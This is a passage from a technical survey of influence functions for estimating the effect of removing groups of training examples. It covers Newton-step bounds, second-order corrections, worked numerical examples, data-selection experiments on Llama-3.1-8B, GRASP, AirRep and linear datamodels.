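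An easy way to remove part of the error caused by the target's curvature is to use influence functions only to estimate the new parameters, then calculate the target at those parameters instead of approximating it linearly. Koh and colleagues recommend this for test loss when the extra computation is feasible, but found that it helped little with self-loss.

Unlike the one-parameter example, the comparison with the Newton step doesn't separate interactions from errors in the estimates for single examples. In the later tests by Rubinstein and Hopkins, which removed at most 5% of the data, correcting those estimates was usually enough to match the Newton step. But errors in the single estimates can't fully explain the results for the largest groups in the 2019 experiments, because when a random quarter of the data is removed and the penalty is weak, the correction N/(N − k) from the previous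 section is about 1.33 even if those estimates are almost exact.

Why is one Newton step so accurate? The proof that Koh and colleagues give says that, for a group of k examples out of N,

|actual effect − Newton estimate| ≤ N k² C_f C_H C_ℓ² / (σ_min + λ)³.

λ is the strength of the penalty, and σ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian without the penalty, which is the curvature in the direction the data constrain least. C_f bounds the slope of the target, C_ℓ bounds the gradient of any one example, and C_H bounds how fast an example's Hessian changes as the parameters move. For squared loss the Hessian never changes, so C_H and the error are both zero.

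For logistic regression, this bound is too loose to explain the results. In their later paper on the Newton step, Rubinstein and Hopkins calculate that bounds of this type grow roughly as k²N/d², where d is the number of features, when the penalty is the one that gives the best test performance. The bounds then get worse as the dataset grows, while the actual error shrinks. Rubinstein and Hopkins avoid this problem by requiring the loss to be well curved only near the end of the Newton step, not for every setting of the parameters.

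For logistic regression on random Gaussian inputs, they find these typical errors in the parameters after removing a random group, up to logarithmic factors:

- Newton step against retraining: kd/N²
- influence function against Newton step: (k^{3/2}d^{1/2} + k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/N²

Dividing the second expression by the first gives √(k/d) + √(d/k). When there are 100 times as many features as removed examples, the gap between the influence and Newton estimates is about ten times the Newton estimate's error, ignoring constants. For the worst possible group, Newton is clearly more accurate than influence only if the group has far fewer examples than there are features.

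The proof assumes that k and d are both much smaller than √N. None of the five datasets from 2019 meets that condition. Dogfish, for example, has 2,048 features and a √N of about 42. Rubinstein and Hopkins expect similar scaling for random groups outside the range their proof covers, but their result is still an idealised explanation of what Koh and colleagues saw.

### What the penalty guarantees

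Self-loss is the easiest target to analyse. Its gradient at θ̂ is g_S, the same vector that drives the parameter shift, so the influence estimate is g_SᵀH⁻¹g_S, which can't be negative. Removing the group's curvature can only make this quantity larger, and the curvature of the target adds a further non-negative amount. Writing σ_max for the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian without the penalty, and leaving out the third-derivative remainder, Koh and colleagues prove that

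influence ≤ Newton ≤ (1 + 3σ_max/(2λ) + σ_max²/(2λ²)) × influence.

On a plot of predicted against actual effects, the groups must then lie in a wedge between two straight lines, to the extent that the Newton estimate is accurate. Koh and colleagues call this a *cone constraint*. It also explains a bias that earlier researchers noticed when they used influence functions to approximate cross-validation, which estimates a model's loss on new data by leaving some examples out of training and testing on them.

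The width of the wedge depends on the penalty. If λ is ten times σ_max, the Newton estimate can be at most about 1.16 times the influence estimate. This limit rises to 3 times when λ equals σ_max and 66 times when λ is a tenth of σ_max. A strong penalty adds curvature that remains whatever data one removes, so the model moves less and the approximation improves. When Koh and colleagues varied the penalty on four of the datasets, using a tenth of MNIST, a stronger penalty generally raised the correlation for all three targets.

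A similar result holds for the test prediction when the group consists of c identical copies of one example. If h is the generalised leverage of each copy,

Newton = influence / (1 − ch),

which matches the amplification formula for copies in least squares. The penalty keeps ch at or below σ_max/(σ_max + λ), so the multiplier can't exceed 1 + σ_max/λ. It approaches this limit when hardly any other data constrain the model in the direction of the copies.

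In the experiments, λ was small compared with σ_max, so the theory allowed the points to fall anywhere in a wide wedge. They instead followed a tight curve through it, and the correlation was much stronger than anything Koh and colleagues could prove.

### Two counterexamples

When the removed groups have different members, no general wedge relates influence to the Newton estimate for test predictions. Koh and colleagues showed this by comparing the two on two artificial datasets.

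In one dataset, removing a group gives a Newton step, (H − H_S)⁻¹g_S, that points in a different direction from the parameter shift predicted by influence, H⁻¹g_S. The effect on a test prediction is the dot product of the shift with the test input x. If the two shifts aren't parallel, x can be chosen to give any pair of predicted and Newton effects, such as a predicted effect of zero and a large Newton effect.

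Koh and colleagues drew 60 examples from each of two overlapping Gaussian clouds in 60 dimensions and trained with a very weak penalty. They searched all pairs of examples and kept the 120 pairs for which the influence and Newton parameter shifts differed most in angle. They then solved for a test input that made the two methods' estimates as uncorrelated as possible. For some pairs, the estimates had opposite signs. Since they chose both the pairs and the test input to produce this failure, the example shows that it can happen but not how often.

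The other dataset shows that influence can rank groups in the wrong order even when it gets every sign right. It contains repeated points on two perpendicular axes, with points of opposite classes on each axis. Each group consists of copies of one point. Every influence estimate is too small, but the multiplier 1/(1 − ch) grows at a different rate on each axis. Koh and colleagues moved the points closer to or further from the origin so that the groups fell on two separate lines, and a low predicted effect no longer implied a low Newton effect.

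This can change how groups rank. Suppose one group of 20 copies has a predicted effect of 1.0 and a leverage of 0.01 per copy, and another group of 20 has a predicted effect of 0.2 and a leverage of 0.045 per copy. The multipliers are 1.25 and 10, so the Newton effects are 1.25 and 2.0. The second group has the larger Newton effect, although its predicted effect is one fifth as large.

### Labelling functions and crowdworkers

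Koh and colleagues also tested groups that arise naturally. The chemical-disease dataset has 28 *labelling functions*, short programs that either label a text or leave it unlabelled. Other researchers had derived them from people's written explanations of their own answers. Each function gives either only positive labels or only negative ones, and its group consists of the examples it labelled. If several functions labelled the same example, Koh and colleagues made one copy for each function and divided the example's weight equally among the copies.

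The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects on test loss was 1. Functions that labelled more examples had more influence, but functions with more accurate labels did not. Koh and colleagues attribute this at least partly to class balance. Removing a function that gives many positive labels makes the model worse on positive test examples and better on negative ones, whether or not the labels were right. They caution against treating the pattern as causal, but it suggests that a labelling function's coverage may matter more than its precision.

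Their other case was MultiNLI, a dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs labelled as agreeing, contradicting or neutral. Crowdworkers had written the second sentence of each pair, and Koh and colleagues treated the examples from each of the 380 workers as a group. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects ranged from 0.77 to 0.86 across genres of text. The model, a logistic regression on averaged word vectors, was only 50.4% accurate on three classes, so the results may not carry over to better models.

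The number of examples a worker wrote poorly predicted their influence. The most prolific worker wrote 35,000 examples, about 9% of the training set, and had a large negative influence. Koh and colleagues describe the direction of this effect inconsistently. In the main text, retraining without this worker made overall test performance worse, but according to the appendix, the worker's examples lowered performance on many genres and had a positive influence on fiction. Many workers had similarly mixed effects, which a single score over the whole test set hides. Their examples helped on fiction, face-to-face conversation and texts about the September 11 attacks but hurt on travel, government and several other genres, or the reverse.

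### Correct order, wrong size

Estimates can rank every group correctly and still get every effect size wrong. Suppose three groups have predicted effects of 1, 2 and 3 and actual effects of 2, 6 and 16. The rank correlation is 1, but every estimate is at most half the actual effect. Multiplying the estimates by one constant wouldn't fix this, because they need factors of 2, 3 and 5.3. Dividing credit in proportion to the estimates would give the third group half the credit, although it accounts for two-thirds of the sum of the three actual effects.

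Ranking the groups correctly is enough to decide which of several data sources to inspect first, but checking whether a model would still meet an accuracy target without one of them requires the size of the effect. If the estimates are consistently too low, they can serve as rough lower limits on how much removing a group would hurt the model. Koh and colleagues suggest this use, though their counterexamples show that the limits aren't guaranteed to hold. When one adds groups instead of removing them, the bias reverses and the estimates are too high.

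Rubinstein and Hopkins offer an explanation for why summed influence so often ranks groups correctly. If most examples have similar leverage, their rescaling factors 1/(1 − h) are similar too. Every group's summed influence is then too small by about the same proportion, which leaves the order unchanged.

By the same reasoning, the order should fail when the groups being compared contain examples with very different leverages. This fits the cats-versus-dogs data, where the ranking broke down. For larger groups the explanation is only partial, because it accounts for errors in the estimates for single examples but not for the interactions between examples.

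### The open question about neural networks

Koh and colleagues ended by asking whether the correlation and under-estimation would also hold for neural networks, whose training loss can have many minima. Later evidence is mixed, and the answer depends heavily on what counts as the actual effect.

Bae and colleagues found almost no agreement between the predicted effects of removing single examples and the effects of retraining from scratch. They trained five kinds of network on a tenth of MNIST, deleted one random example at a time, and compared the predicted and actual changes in test loss. The rank correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.12. These figures are rough because each network had only 20 deletions, but all are far below the values for logistic regression. The rank correlations were between 0.52 and 0.99 when the comparison was instead with removals that keep the network close to its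 old predictions.

In one of these networks, the error from the linear approximation rose sharply as Bae and colleagues removed a larger share of the training data. The difference between retraining from scratch and continuing from the trained parameters also grew.

Summed influence works better on some networks. *DeGLIF for Label Noise Robust Node Classification using GNNs* (2025) tested it on graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network of connected items. Pearson's correlation between predicted and actual changes in validation loss was slightly lower for groups than for single nodes, but stayed above 0.75 for groups of up to 200 nodes. Pearson's correlation measures how close the relation is to a straight line, so, like a rank correlation, it would stay high even if every estimate were too small by the same factor.

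Similarity within the groups also matters. When Heo and colleagues grouped similar examples, the rank correlation between summed influence and the results of retraining ranged from strong on MNIST to near zero on harder tasks.

The spread of influence scores within a group may help identify when their sum is an unreliable estimate of the effect of removing the group. A predicted effect near zero can mean that every member has a weak influence, or that strong opposing influences cancel out. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, measure the spread as half the variance of the members' influence scores for a given test example. They removed random groups from a logistic regression on Dogfish, a multilayer network on MNIST and a larger image network on CIFAR-10, and found that a wider spread tended to go with a larger error in the summed estimate. They measured this error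 against a form of removal that keeps the model close to its old predictions, so the finding applies to approximations around a trained model and may not extend to retraining from scratch. The spread also doesn't limit the error, so two groups with the same spread can have very different errors.

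## Second-order corrections to group influence

Summed influence functions leave out both the curvature lost with the removed examples and the curvature of the target function. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2020) accounts for the lost curvature to improve the estimate of how far the parameters move. Heo and colleagues keep the ordinary estimate of the parameter shift and account for the target's curvature to improve the estimate of how the target responds. Both corrections contain terms for pairs of examples, so neither is additive, and they can change an estimate in opposite directions.

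### Correcting the parameter shift

Let H again be the Hessian of the average training loss over N examples, and let g_S and H_S be the sums of the group's gradients and Hessians. Let u_i = H⁻¹g_i be the direction in which removing example i moves the parameters, and let u_S be their sum over the group.

Suppose the group fades out gradually as a number t goes from 0 to 1. The parameters θ(t) then minimise

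(1/N) Σ ℓ(z_i, θ) − (t/N) Σ_S ℓ(z_i, θ).

The influence function follows the initial slope of this path. A second-order expansion also follows its bend, so let θ(t) = θ̂ + tδ₁ + t²δ₂. The gradient of the objective stays zero for every t. If third derivatives are small enough to ignore, the average gradient at θ(t) is H times the shift, and the group's gradient is g_S plus H_S times the shift. This gives

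H(tδ₁ + t²δ₂) − (t/N)(g_S + tH_Sδ₁) = 0,

leaving out terms in t³. The equation holds for every t only if the terms in t and the terms in t² cancel separately. The terms in t give δ₁ = u_S/N, which is the ordinary influence estimate. The terms in t² give Hδ₂ = H_Sδ₁/N. At t = 1, when the group is gone,

parameter shift ≈ (1/N) u_S + (1/N²) H⁻¹H_S u_S.

Multiplying the estimated parameter change by the target's gradient ∇f gives the estimated removal effect. In linear regression, the second-order correction is the M_S term of the series I + M_S + M_S² + …, and a full Newton step would also include the later terms. The product H_S u_S is a sum over all pairs of examples in the group, and each term combines one example's curvature with another's gradient.

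Basu and colleagues use a slightly different path. As the group fades, they raise the weight of the remaining examples so that the total stays constant. If the group makes up a fraction p of the data, their shift is

(1/N) · (1 − 2p)/(1 − p)² · u_S + (1/N²) · 1/(1 − p)² · H⁻¹H_S u_S.

When the group's curvature is typical of the whole dataset, this simplifies to the ordinary influence estimate divided by 1 − p. This is equivalent to multiplying the estimate by N/(N − k), the factor Rubinstein and Hopkins later used for large random removals.

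### Correcting the target function

Heo and colleagues start from a second-order expansion of the target around the trained parameters. For a shift δ,

f(θ̂ + δ) − f(θ̂) ≈ ∇fᵀδ + ½ δᵀH_f δ,

where H_f is the Hessian of the target. They then insert the first-order shift δ = u_S/N:

estimated removal effect = (1/N) ∇fᵀu_S + (1/2N²) u_SᵀH_f u_S.

Because u_S is a sum over the group, the quadratic part splits into one term for each example and one for each pair:

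u_SᵀH_f u_S = Σ κ(i,i) + 2 Σ κ(i,j), with κ(i,j) = u_iᵀH_f u_j.

The second sum counts each pair once. Heo and colleagues call the whole quadratic part the interaction term, but the κ(i,i) terms correct the estimates for single examples and would be present even if no examples interacted. The estimated interaction of a pair is κ(i,j)/N².

If the target is a loss that curves upwards in every direction, κ(i,j) measures how similarly examples i and j affect it. κ is positive when their shifts point the same way, zero when they are unrelated, and negative when they oppose each other. For c identical copies of an example, the linear part of the estimate is proportional to c and the quadratic part to c². When a group is added instead of removed, the linear part changes sign and the quadratic part stays the same.

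When the target is linear in the parameters, H_f is zero and this correction disappears. This is true of the linear-regression predictions that Hu and colleagues analyze, where the amplification comes entirely from the parameter shift. Heo and colleagues, however, cite that analysis when they suggest that the missing pair terms explain why sums underestimate the effect of removing similar examples.

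### A worked example with ten numbers

A constructed example shows how the corrections can disagree. The training data are eight 0s and two 1s. The model is a single number θ fitted by least squares, so θ is the mean of the data, 0.2. The target is f = ½θ², the squared-error loss on a test example whose true value is 0.

Removing one of the 1s leaves a mean of 1/9, a shift of −0.089. Two such shifts sum to −0.178, but removing both 1s lowers the mean to 0, a shift of −0.200. The second removal has the larger effect because each number has more weight in the mean when fewer remain.

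Removing both 1s shows amplification in the parameter, but it lowers the loss by less than the sum of the two single removals. The loss starts at 0.0200, falls to 0.0062 when one 1 is gone, and reaches 0 when both are gone. Each single removal lowers it by 0.0138, for a sum of 0.0277, while removing both lowers it by only 0.0200. The second removal moves the mean further than the first, but the loss curve is flatter by then, with a slope of 0.111 compared with 0.2 at the start. The shortfall isn't cancellation, since removing both 1s still lowers the loss more than removing one.

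Each 1 has a gradient of −0.8, and every Hessian, including the target's, equals 1. The first-order shift is −1.6/10 = −0.160, and multiplying it by the initial slope of 0.2 gives a loss estimate of −0.0320. The parameter correction adds (2 × −1.6)/100 = −0.032 to the shift, bringing it to −0.192. The target correction leaves the shift at −0.160 and adds ½ × 0.160² = 0.0128 to the loss estimate.

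| Method | Removing both 1s | Sum of two single removals | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact retraining | −0.0200 | −0.0277 | +0.0077 |
| First-order influence | −0.0320 | −0.0320 | 0 |
| Parameter correction only | −0.0384 | −0.0352 | −0.0032 |
| Target correction only | −0.0192 | −0.0256 | +0.0064 |
| Both corrections | −0.0200 | −0.0275 | +0.0075 |

The parameter correction alone gives a much better estimate of the shift but a worse estimate of the loss, and its interaction has the wrong sign. First-order influence underestimates the shift and does not account for the flattening of the loss. These errors partly offset each other, so correcting only the first makes the loss estimate worse. Basu and colleagues' reweighted formula gets the shift exactly right, at −0.200, but with a linear target it predicts a loss change of −0.0400, twice the true value.

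The last row uses the improved shift of −0.192 in both parts of the target's expansion. Adding the two corrections separately to the first-order estimate gives a different result, −0.0256, because the quadratic part still uses the old shift.

If the test example's true value is 1 instead of 0, removing the two 1s together raises the loss by 0.180, while the increases from removing each one alone sum to 0.150. First-order influence predicts an increase of 0.128. The prediction rises to 0.154 with the parameter correction, 0.141 with the target correction, and 0.172 with both. The loss gets steeper as the mean moves away from 1, so each correction raises the prediction and brings it closer to the actual increase.

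### Better parameter estimates in logistic regression

Basu and colleagues tested their formula on logistic regression by removing groups that made up 1.6% to 60% of the training data and retraining. They mainly studied the loss on one misclassified test example and measured the Pearson correlation between estimated and actual effects.

When half of the MNIST digits were removed, the second-order estimates had a correlation with the actual effect more than 55% higher than the first-order estimates did. For random groups of more than 36% of the data, the gain in correlation was almost always above 40%, though it didn't rise steadily with group size. Small random groups showed little gain because removing them barely changes the model. Removing groups drawn from a single class shifts the model further in one direction, and the gain for these groups was at least 15% at every size.

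Rescaling alone can't account for these gains. Each correlation compares groups of the same size, so a factor such as N/(N − k) would multiply every estimate equally and leave the correlation unchanged. The improvement must come from H_S, which differs between groups of the same size. The second-order estimates were also close in magnitude to the actual effects on 10,000 synthetic points, even with 60% of the data removed.

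The results were much weaker for a network with two hidden layers trained on MNIST. With 10% to 50% of the data removed, both methods underestimated the actual effects, and neither correlated significantly with them. The second-order estimates were only marginally better. The correction still takes much less computation than retraining. On MNIST it took 28 seconds on average, compared with 17 for first-order influence.

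### Tests on deliberately similar groups

Heo and colleagues used the average loss on held-out data as their target, which probably favours their correction. If the held-out data resemble the training data, a trained model is already close to a minimum of this loss. The gradient of the loss is then small, so the parameter correction, which enters the estimate only through that gradient, has little effect. *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) takes this reasoning further for single examples by expanding the validation loss to second order and treating the validation gradient as approaching zero. Basu and colleagues instead used the loss on one misclassified example, which usually has a much larger gradient.

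Heo and colleagues compared the methods on six pairs of dataset and model: logistic regression on MNIST, a small layered network on MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), Concrete and Parkinsons, and the image network ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. Concrete and Parkinsons are regression problems, in which the model predicts a number instead of a class. To build a group, they picked a random training example and added the examples for which the model made the most similar predictions. They built 50 groups per pair, each with 400 members, or 100 for Concrete.

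They retrained from scratch without each group and measured the Spearman rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss. The target correction had the highest correlation for all six pairs, exceeding that of first-order influence by up to 0.67. All groups within a pair had the same size, so differences in size couldn't inflate the correlations, whereas they could in the 2019 experiments. With only 50 groups, the smaller differences are uncertain, but a gain of 0.67 is far too large to be sampling error.

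The gain can't come mainly from better estimates for single examples, because the pair terms dominate when the members' shifts point in similar directions. A group of 400 has 400 κ(i,i) terms and 79,800 pairs, and each pair counts twice in the quadratic part.

The parameter correction was unstable. Adding it to the target correction either barely changed the correlation or lowered it substantially. Heo and colleagues attribute this to the path θ(t), which may not be smooth when a network's loss has many minima, whereas the target is a smooth function of the parameters. Basu and colleagues write their own formula as a sum over pairs, so Heo and colleagues overstate the difference when they argue that the parameter correction has no comparable pairwise structure. But those pair terms mix one example's curvature with another's gradient, so they don't measure similarity as κ does.

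Two other additive methods, TRAK and TracIn, performed about as well as first-order influence. TRAK compares randomly compressed gradients, and TracIn adds up gradient similarities at checkpoints saved during training.

### Labels and the sign of the interaction

In logistic regression, κ has a simple form. If σ_i is the predicted probability that example i belongs to class 1 and y_i is its label, 0 or 1, the gradient of its loss is (σ_i − y_i)x_i. Removing it therefore moves the parameters in the direction (σ_i − y_i)H⁻¹x_i, and substituting this into κ gives

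κ(a,b) = (σ_a − y_a)(σ_b − y_b) · x_aᵀM x_b, with M = H⁻¹H_f H⁻¹.

The last factor measures how similar the two inputs are in the directions that matter for the target. The error σ − y is negative for every example labelled 1 and positive for every example labelled 0. So when the last factor is positive, κ is positive if the labels agree, which means the examples are redundant, and negative if the labels differ, which means they are complementary.

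The interaction also depends on the size of the errors. Suppose a has label 1 and a predicted probability of 0.8, and b has a predicted probability of 0.7. The product of their errors is (−0.2)(−0.3) = 0.06 if b also has label 1, and (−0.2)(0.7) = −0.14 if b has label 0. Examples whose labels the model predicts with near certainty hardly interact.

Heo and colleagues connect the negative case to the idea that similar examples from different classes help to define the boundary between them. But the formula also estimates a favourable interaction for two identical inputs with contradictory labels, even though the pair may provide no useful training signal. The two examples pull the parameters in opposite directions, so adding both moves the model less than adding only the one with the larger error. The interaction is favourable because this combined shift has a smaller curvature penalty than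 the two separate shifts together.

For a neural network, the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters replaces x_i. With several classes, each example has one error per class, and the dot product of two examples' error vectors replaces the product of their errors. Heo and colleagues work out a simple case in which the model gives the correct class a probability of 1 − δ and divides δ equally among the others. With C classes, the dot product is δ²C/(C − 1) for two examples of the same class and −δ²C/(C − 1)² for two examples of different classes. With ten classes, the complementary term is therefore a ninth as large as the redundant one.

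The computed values of κ fit this pattern for logistic regression on MNIST, the layered network on FashionMNIST and ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. On average, κ was highest within a single class and lowest between classes that look alike. Heo and colleagues didn't retrain the models without individual pairs, so these results only check how the estimator behaves.

### Selecting data for fine-tuning

The pair terms can also guide the choice of new training data. Starting with nothing selected, the method of Heo and colleagues repeatedly adds the candidate i with the lowest value of

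−(1/N) ∇fᵀu_i + (1/N²) u_SᵀH_f u_i + (1/2N²) u_iᵀH_f u_i,

where S is the set selected so far. The first term rewards a candidate that lowers the target loss on its own, and the second penalises one that acts like the examples already chosen. The third is the candidate's own curvature term. Additive influence uses only the first term, so it tends to choose many examples of the same kind.

On MNIST and FashionMNIST, Heo and colleagues selected images from pools of 5,000 and trained small networks on them. When the selections were small, selecting by additive influence yielded images from only a few classes, and the networks did worse than those trained on random selections. Adding the pair terms made the mix of classes about as varied as in random selection and gave the lowest test loss.

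They then tried it on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. For each of seven tasks, they separately selected 13,534 (5%) of about 270,000 instruction-response examples. The table shows three tasks and the average over all seven. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, AQuA of multiple-choice algebra questions, and SQuAD of reading-comprehension questions.

| Selection method | GSM8K | AQuA | SQuAD | Average of seven tasks |
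|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.75 | 24.65 | 75.76 | 63.00 |
| Additive influence | 19.35 | 20.63 | 76.92 | 57.31 |
| LESS (gradient similarity) | 41.83 | 8.82 | 76.73 | 61.17 |
| RDS+ (text similarity) | 58.44 | 24.65 | 57.60 | 61.09 |
| NV-Embed (text similarity) | 57.97 | 8.43 | 76.52 | 61.82 |
| Influence with pair terms | 52.69 | 30.94 | 79.87 | 66.85 |

With the pair terms, the average was 9.5 points higher than with additive influence and 3.9 higher than with random selection. GSM8K accounts for about two-thirds of additive influence's shortfall against random selection. It is also the clear exception to the method's success, as both text-similarity methods beat it there by more than five points. Heo and colleagues suspect that GSM8K's problems are so uniform that finding near-identical examples is enough. The method also scored slightly below the best alternative on ECQA, a commonsense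 task (71.17 against 71.75).

Computing the pair terms added about 50 seconds per task to the roughly 31 GPU-hours needed for additive influence. The experiment is good evidence for penalising redundancy when selecting data, but it doesn't directly test the formula's predictions of group effects. The formula estimates the effect of adding examples to an existing training set, whereas the final models started again from the pretrained Llama and trained only on the selected examples.

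### Where the expansions fail

Neither expansion goes beyond pairwise interactions. The target correction assigns zero to every interaction among three or more examples, so it can't represent three interchangeable examples that matter only when all of them are removed. The parameter correction also omits large higher-order terms when a group holds most of the curvature in some direction. For four copies of a point in linear regression, each with leverage 0.20, the true effect is 5 times the summed first-order influence estimate. The second-order correction multiplies that estimate by only 1.8, which gives 36% of the true effect.

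Both methods also use gradients and curvature only at the trained parameters, so neither can account for cases where a retrained network converges to a different solution. The high rank correlations on similar groups are encouraging, but they show only that the order of the effects is roughly right and don't test their sizes.

The Hessians are approximations in all but the smallest models. For networks, Heo and colleagues replace H with a simplified matrix that has no negative curvature, add damping, and ignore curvature between layers. The meaning of κ also depends on H_f. If the target curves downwards in some direction, two examples that push the model in that direction have a negative pair term there, so similar examples can look complementary.

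### GRASP

Computing Hessians during pretraining is expensive, and Min, Chen and Li (2026), in *GRASP*, replace them with a cheaper measure of similarity. They begin with a bound. Suppose the target loss has gradient g and curves by at most β in any direction, and the training examples in a set T together move the parameters by −η Σ u_i, where η is a step size. The loss then falls by at least

η Σ gᵀu_i − (βη²/2) ‖Σ u_i‖².

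Expanding the squared length gives a penalty proportional to u_iᵀu_j for each pair. This is κ with the target's Hessian replaced by a constant, so it penalises any two examples that move the parameters in the same direction, even if the target is insensitive to it.

GRASP departs further from the bound to save computation. It describes each text with two compressed vectors, one from the model's last hidden layer and one from its prediction errors, and uses these vectors to measure similarity between texts. Min and colleagues also fit the weights of the penalty terms on development tasks, so the final score is partly a fitted model. Once the vectors are available, GRASP can score 100,000 subsets in about five seconds.

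They tested the method on a language model with 50 million parameters and a pool of 10 billion tokens of web text, retraining on many subsets of the pool. Averaged over five question-answering benchmarks, the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance was 0.361 for GRASP, 0.174 for TracIn and 0.118 for TRAK. Their controls help to separate interactions from other improvements:

| Version of GRASP | Rank correlation |
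|---|---|
| Additive relevance scores only | 0.086 |
| Relevance scores and each example's own squared length | 0.187 |
| Pair terms only | 0.246 |
| Pair similarities shuffled among pairs | 0.237 |
| Full method | 0.360 |

The squared length of each example's vector is an additive score, so the rise from 0.086 to 0.187 does not come from interactions. Shuffling keeps the same pair similarities but assigns them to the wrong pairs, so the resulting drop from 0.360 to 0.237 is the best evidence that it matters which examples resemble each other. The additive core is also a weak baseline, with a lower correlation than TracIn.

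GRASP's advantage over its additive core depended on how much data was missing. In Min and colleagues' tests on SciQ, a set of science questions, GRASP's correlation was 0.503 with half the pool retained, compared with 0.285 for the additive core. At 95% retention the correlations were 0.279 and 0.065, and at 99% both were 0.210. This is consistent with the algebra. If each example is missing with probability q, the expected sum of the single terms grows with q and that of the pair terms with q², since few pairs are missing together when q is small.

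### Learned pooling

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, learn how to combine examples from the results of retraining. Their system, AirRep, turns each text into a vector. If s_i is the dot product of training example i's vector with the test example's, the score of a group is

Σ α_i s_i, with α_i = exp(|s_i|) / Σ exp(|s_j|),

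where the lower sum runs over the group. The weights add up to 1, and examples with strong positive or negative scores receive more of the total. A group with scores 2 and 0 gets a combined score of 1.76, while a plain average would give 1. The result isn't additive, because adding an example changes the weights of all the others.

To train AirRep, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a half-billion-parameter language model separately on 10,000 subsets of 1,000 examples each. AirRep learned to predict which of two subsets would give the lower loss on a test example. On four unseen datasets, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.262. A version with learned vectors but a plain average instead of a weighted one reached 0.198, and the best gradient-based method reached 0.185. Adding AirRep's weighting to methods that hadn't been trained with it helped only marginally.

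This pooling captures a narrower kind of interaction than κ does. Its weights depend only on how each training example relates to the test example, so two copies of one text receive the same group score as two different texts with the same individual scores. Sun and colleagues derive a higher-order influence formula in which the weights also depend on similarity within the group, and describe their pooling as a simplified version of it. In that derivation they expand the target only to first order, on the grounds that the parameter shift usually captures the main second-order effects, though it doesn't in the ten-number example.

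### Pair terms along a training run

Other methods add up interactions while the model trains. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) estimates each example's Shapley value at every update and sums the results. An example's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the examples could be added. The second-order version of the method includes pair terms between training examples and needs one extra backward pass per update. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) adapts the method to Adam, a common training algorithm, but its formula is first-order, without pair terms. *JI2S* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses joint influence within groups to select instruction data. Heo and colleagues distinguish such methods from their own because such methods describe one training run, whereas a removal effect compares two. Shapley values also divide each interaction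 among the examples involved, so the output is again one score per example, and adding those scores can't recover the effect of removing a particular group.

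## Tests of whether linear datamodels predict removals

Influence functions and their corrections estimate removal effects from the gradients of a trained model. A linear datamodel learns one number per training example from the results of many retrainings, so it needs no assumption about the shape of the loss. It therefore tests additivity in deep networks directly. If the best-fitting fixed contributions failed to predict how retrained networks behave, no other method of adding up scores could do better. In 2022 Ilyas and colleagues ran this test on about four million trained networks.

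### Fitting the datamodel

The procedure for one test image has five steps:

1. Choose a fraction α and draw many random subsets of the training set, each containing that fraction of the examples.
2. Train a network from scratch on each subset.
3. Record each network's margin on the test image, here its raw score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. A negative margin means a wrong answer.
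4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from which examples were in the subset.
5. Compare its predictions with the results of training on new random subsets.

Write z_i(S) = 1 if example i is in the subset S and 0 if not, and f(S) for the margin after training on S. With m trained networks, step 4 finds the constant w₀ and the weights w_i that minimise

(1/m) Σ_S (w₀ + Σ_i w_i z_i(S) − f(S))² + λ Σ_i |w_i|.

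The last term penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero, because a prediction is expected to depend on relatively few training examples. Without this term, a datamodel fitted to 300,000 networks had a larger error on new subsets than one fitted to 10,000 networks with a well-chosen λ. The predicted effect of removing a group is minus the sum of its members' weights.

Ilyas and colleagues used the margin because it suits a linear fit better than a probability does. They could reuse the same networks for every test image, since only the recorded margins differ. Their datasets were CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, and FMoW, with 21,404 satellite images in 62 categories of land use.

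| Fraction of training set used | CIFAR-10 networks | Their accuracy | FMoW networks | Their accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 | 71.6% | – | – |
| 20% | 750,000 | 81.6% | 375,000 | 14.7% |
| 50% | 300,000 | 89.6% | 150,000 | 26.0% |
| 75% | 600,000 | 91.8% | 300,000 | 31.2% |

Networks trained on all the data reached 93.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 33.8% on FMoW. A datamodel describes networks trained on a chosen fraction of the data, and at 10% these are much less accurate than the full-data networks whose training data people usually want to understand.

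### Predictions for new random subsets

To check the fit on CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained 100 networks on each new subset and averaged their margins, which removes most of the training noise. With subsets of half the data, the correlation between predicted and actual margins was above 0.99.

This figure pools many test images. Some images are easy and have a high margin whichever training subset is used, so a predictor that used only each image's average margin would achieve a positive correlation. But plots for three randomly chosen images also show a strong linear relation within each image. Ilyas and colleagues had little explanation for why a linear function should describe the training of a deep network so well, and left the question open.

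### Why a good fit can miss a group

A datamodel can predict random subsets almost perfectly and still be wrong about a particular group. Suppose that k training examples are interchangeable, and any one of them is enough to raise the target function by 0.30. If each example is in a random subset with probability α, a given example makes a difference only when the other k − 1 are all missing, which happens with probability (1 − α)^(k−1). Ignoring the penalty, the regression gives it a weight of 0.30(1 − α)^(k−1). Removing the whole group really lowers the target by 0.30, but the datamodel predicts k times one weight, so

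predicted effect / actual effect = k(1 − α)^(k−1).

| Interchangeable examples | α = 10% | α = 20% | α = 50% | α = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 3.28 | 2.05 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 3.87 | 1.34 | 0.02 | less than 0.01 |
| 20 | 2.70 | 0.29 | less than 0.01 | less than 0.01 |

With half-size subsets, the prediction is exactly right for removing a pair but captures only 2% of the effect of removing ten. All ten are missing from only one subset in 1,024, so the regression has almost no data on what happens without them. Because such subsets are rare, the error also barely affects the held-out fit. If additive effects of other examples gave the target a standard deviation of 0.10 across subsets, the correlation on new subsets would still be above 0.99.

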